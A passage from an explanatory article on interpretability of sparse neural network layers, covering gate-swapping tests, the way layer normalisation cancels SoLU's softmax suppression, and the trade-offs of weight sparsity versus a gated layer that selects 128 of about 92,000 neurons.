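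Schug also tested whether the selections affect the model's predictions. In sentences such as "The turtle was", Schug replaced the gating weights with those from a sentence about another noun and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's usual adjective. The effect was moderate. It was larger when Schug replaced the weights at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves such facts as soon as it reads the noun.

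None of these tests measured whether a single neuron has a clear meaning, and none used an ordinary model for comparison. The groups may be weak evidence about the design, because the gate's scores are linear functions of the residual stream. If the stream already represents "dog" and "cat" similarly, the gate will tend to select similar sets of neurons for them.

### Simpler computation or simpler units?

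For SoLU, the algebra gives a fairly clear answer. Softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same number, and the normalisation that follows removes any common factor. So for any input x,

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

where LN is layer normalisation. The right-hand side has no competition between neurons before the normalisation, but the rest of the model receives exactly the same values. The exponential still favours large activations, so SoLU can change what the model learns. But the suppression that makes the neurons look so clean is visible only at the point where researchers inspect them. When Elhage and colleagues left the normalisation out, the suppression was real and the model paid for it.

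Weight sparsity simplifies the computation itself, because a missing connection is missing on every input. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* makes this the main argument for the method, but acknowledges that it comes at "a terrible cost". Pruning then simplifies further, in a way that may not match the model, so a small circuit can still oversimplify a sparse network.

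In sgatlin, the part of the layer that processes a token is simple once we know which neurons the gate selected. A ReLU layer is also linear once we know which of its neurons are on, but it might use thousands of neurons where sgatlin uses 128. This makes each neuron's contribution easier to follow in sgatlin. Much of the work of interpreting the layer is then explaining why the gate chose those 128 neurons from about 92,000, which depends on the whole input vector.
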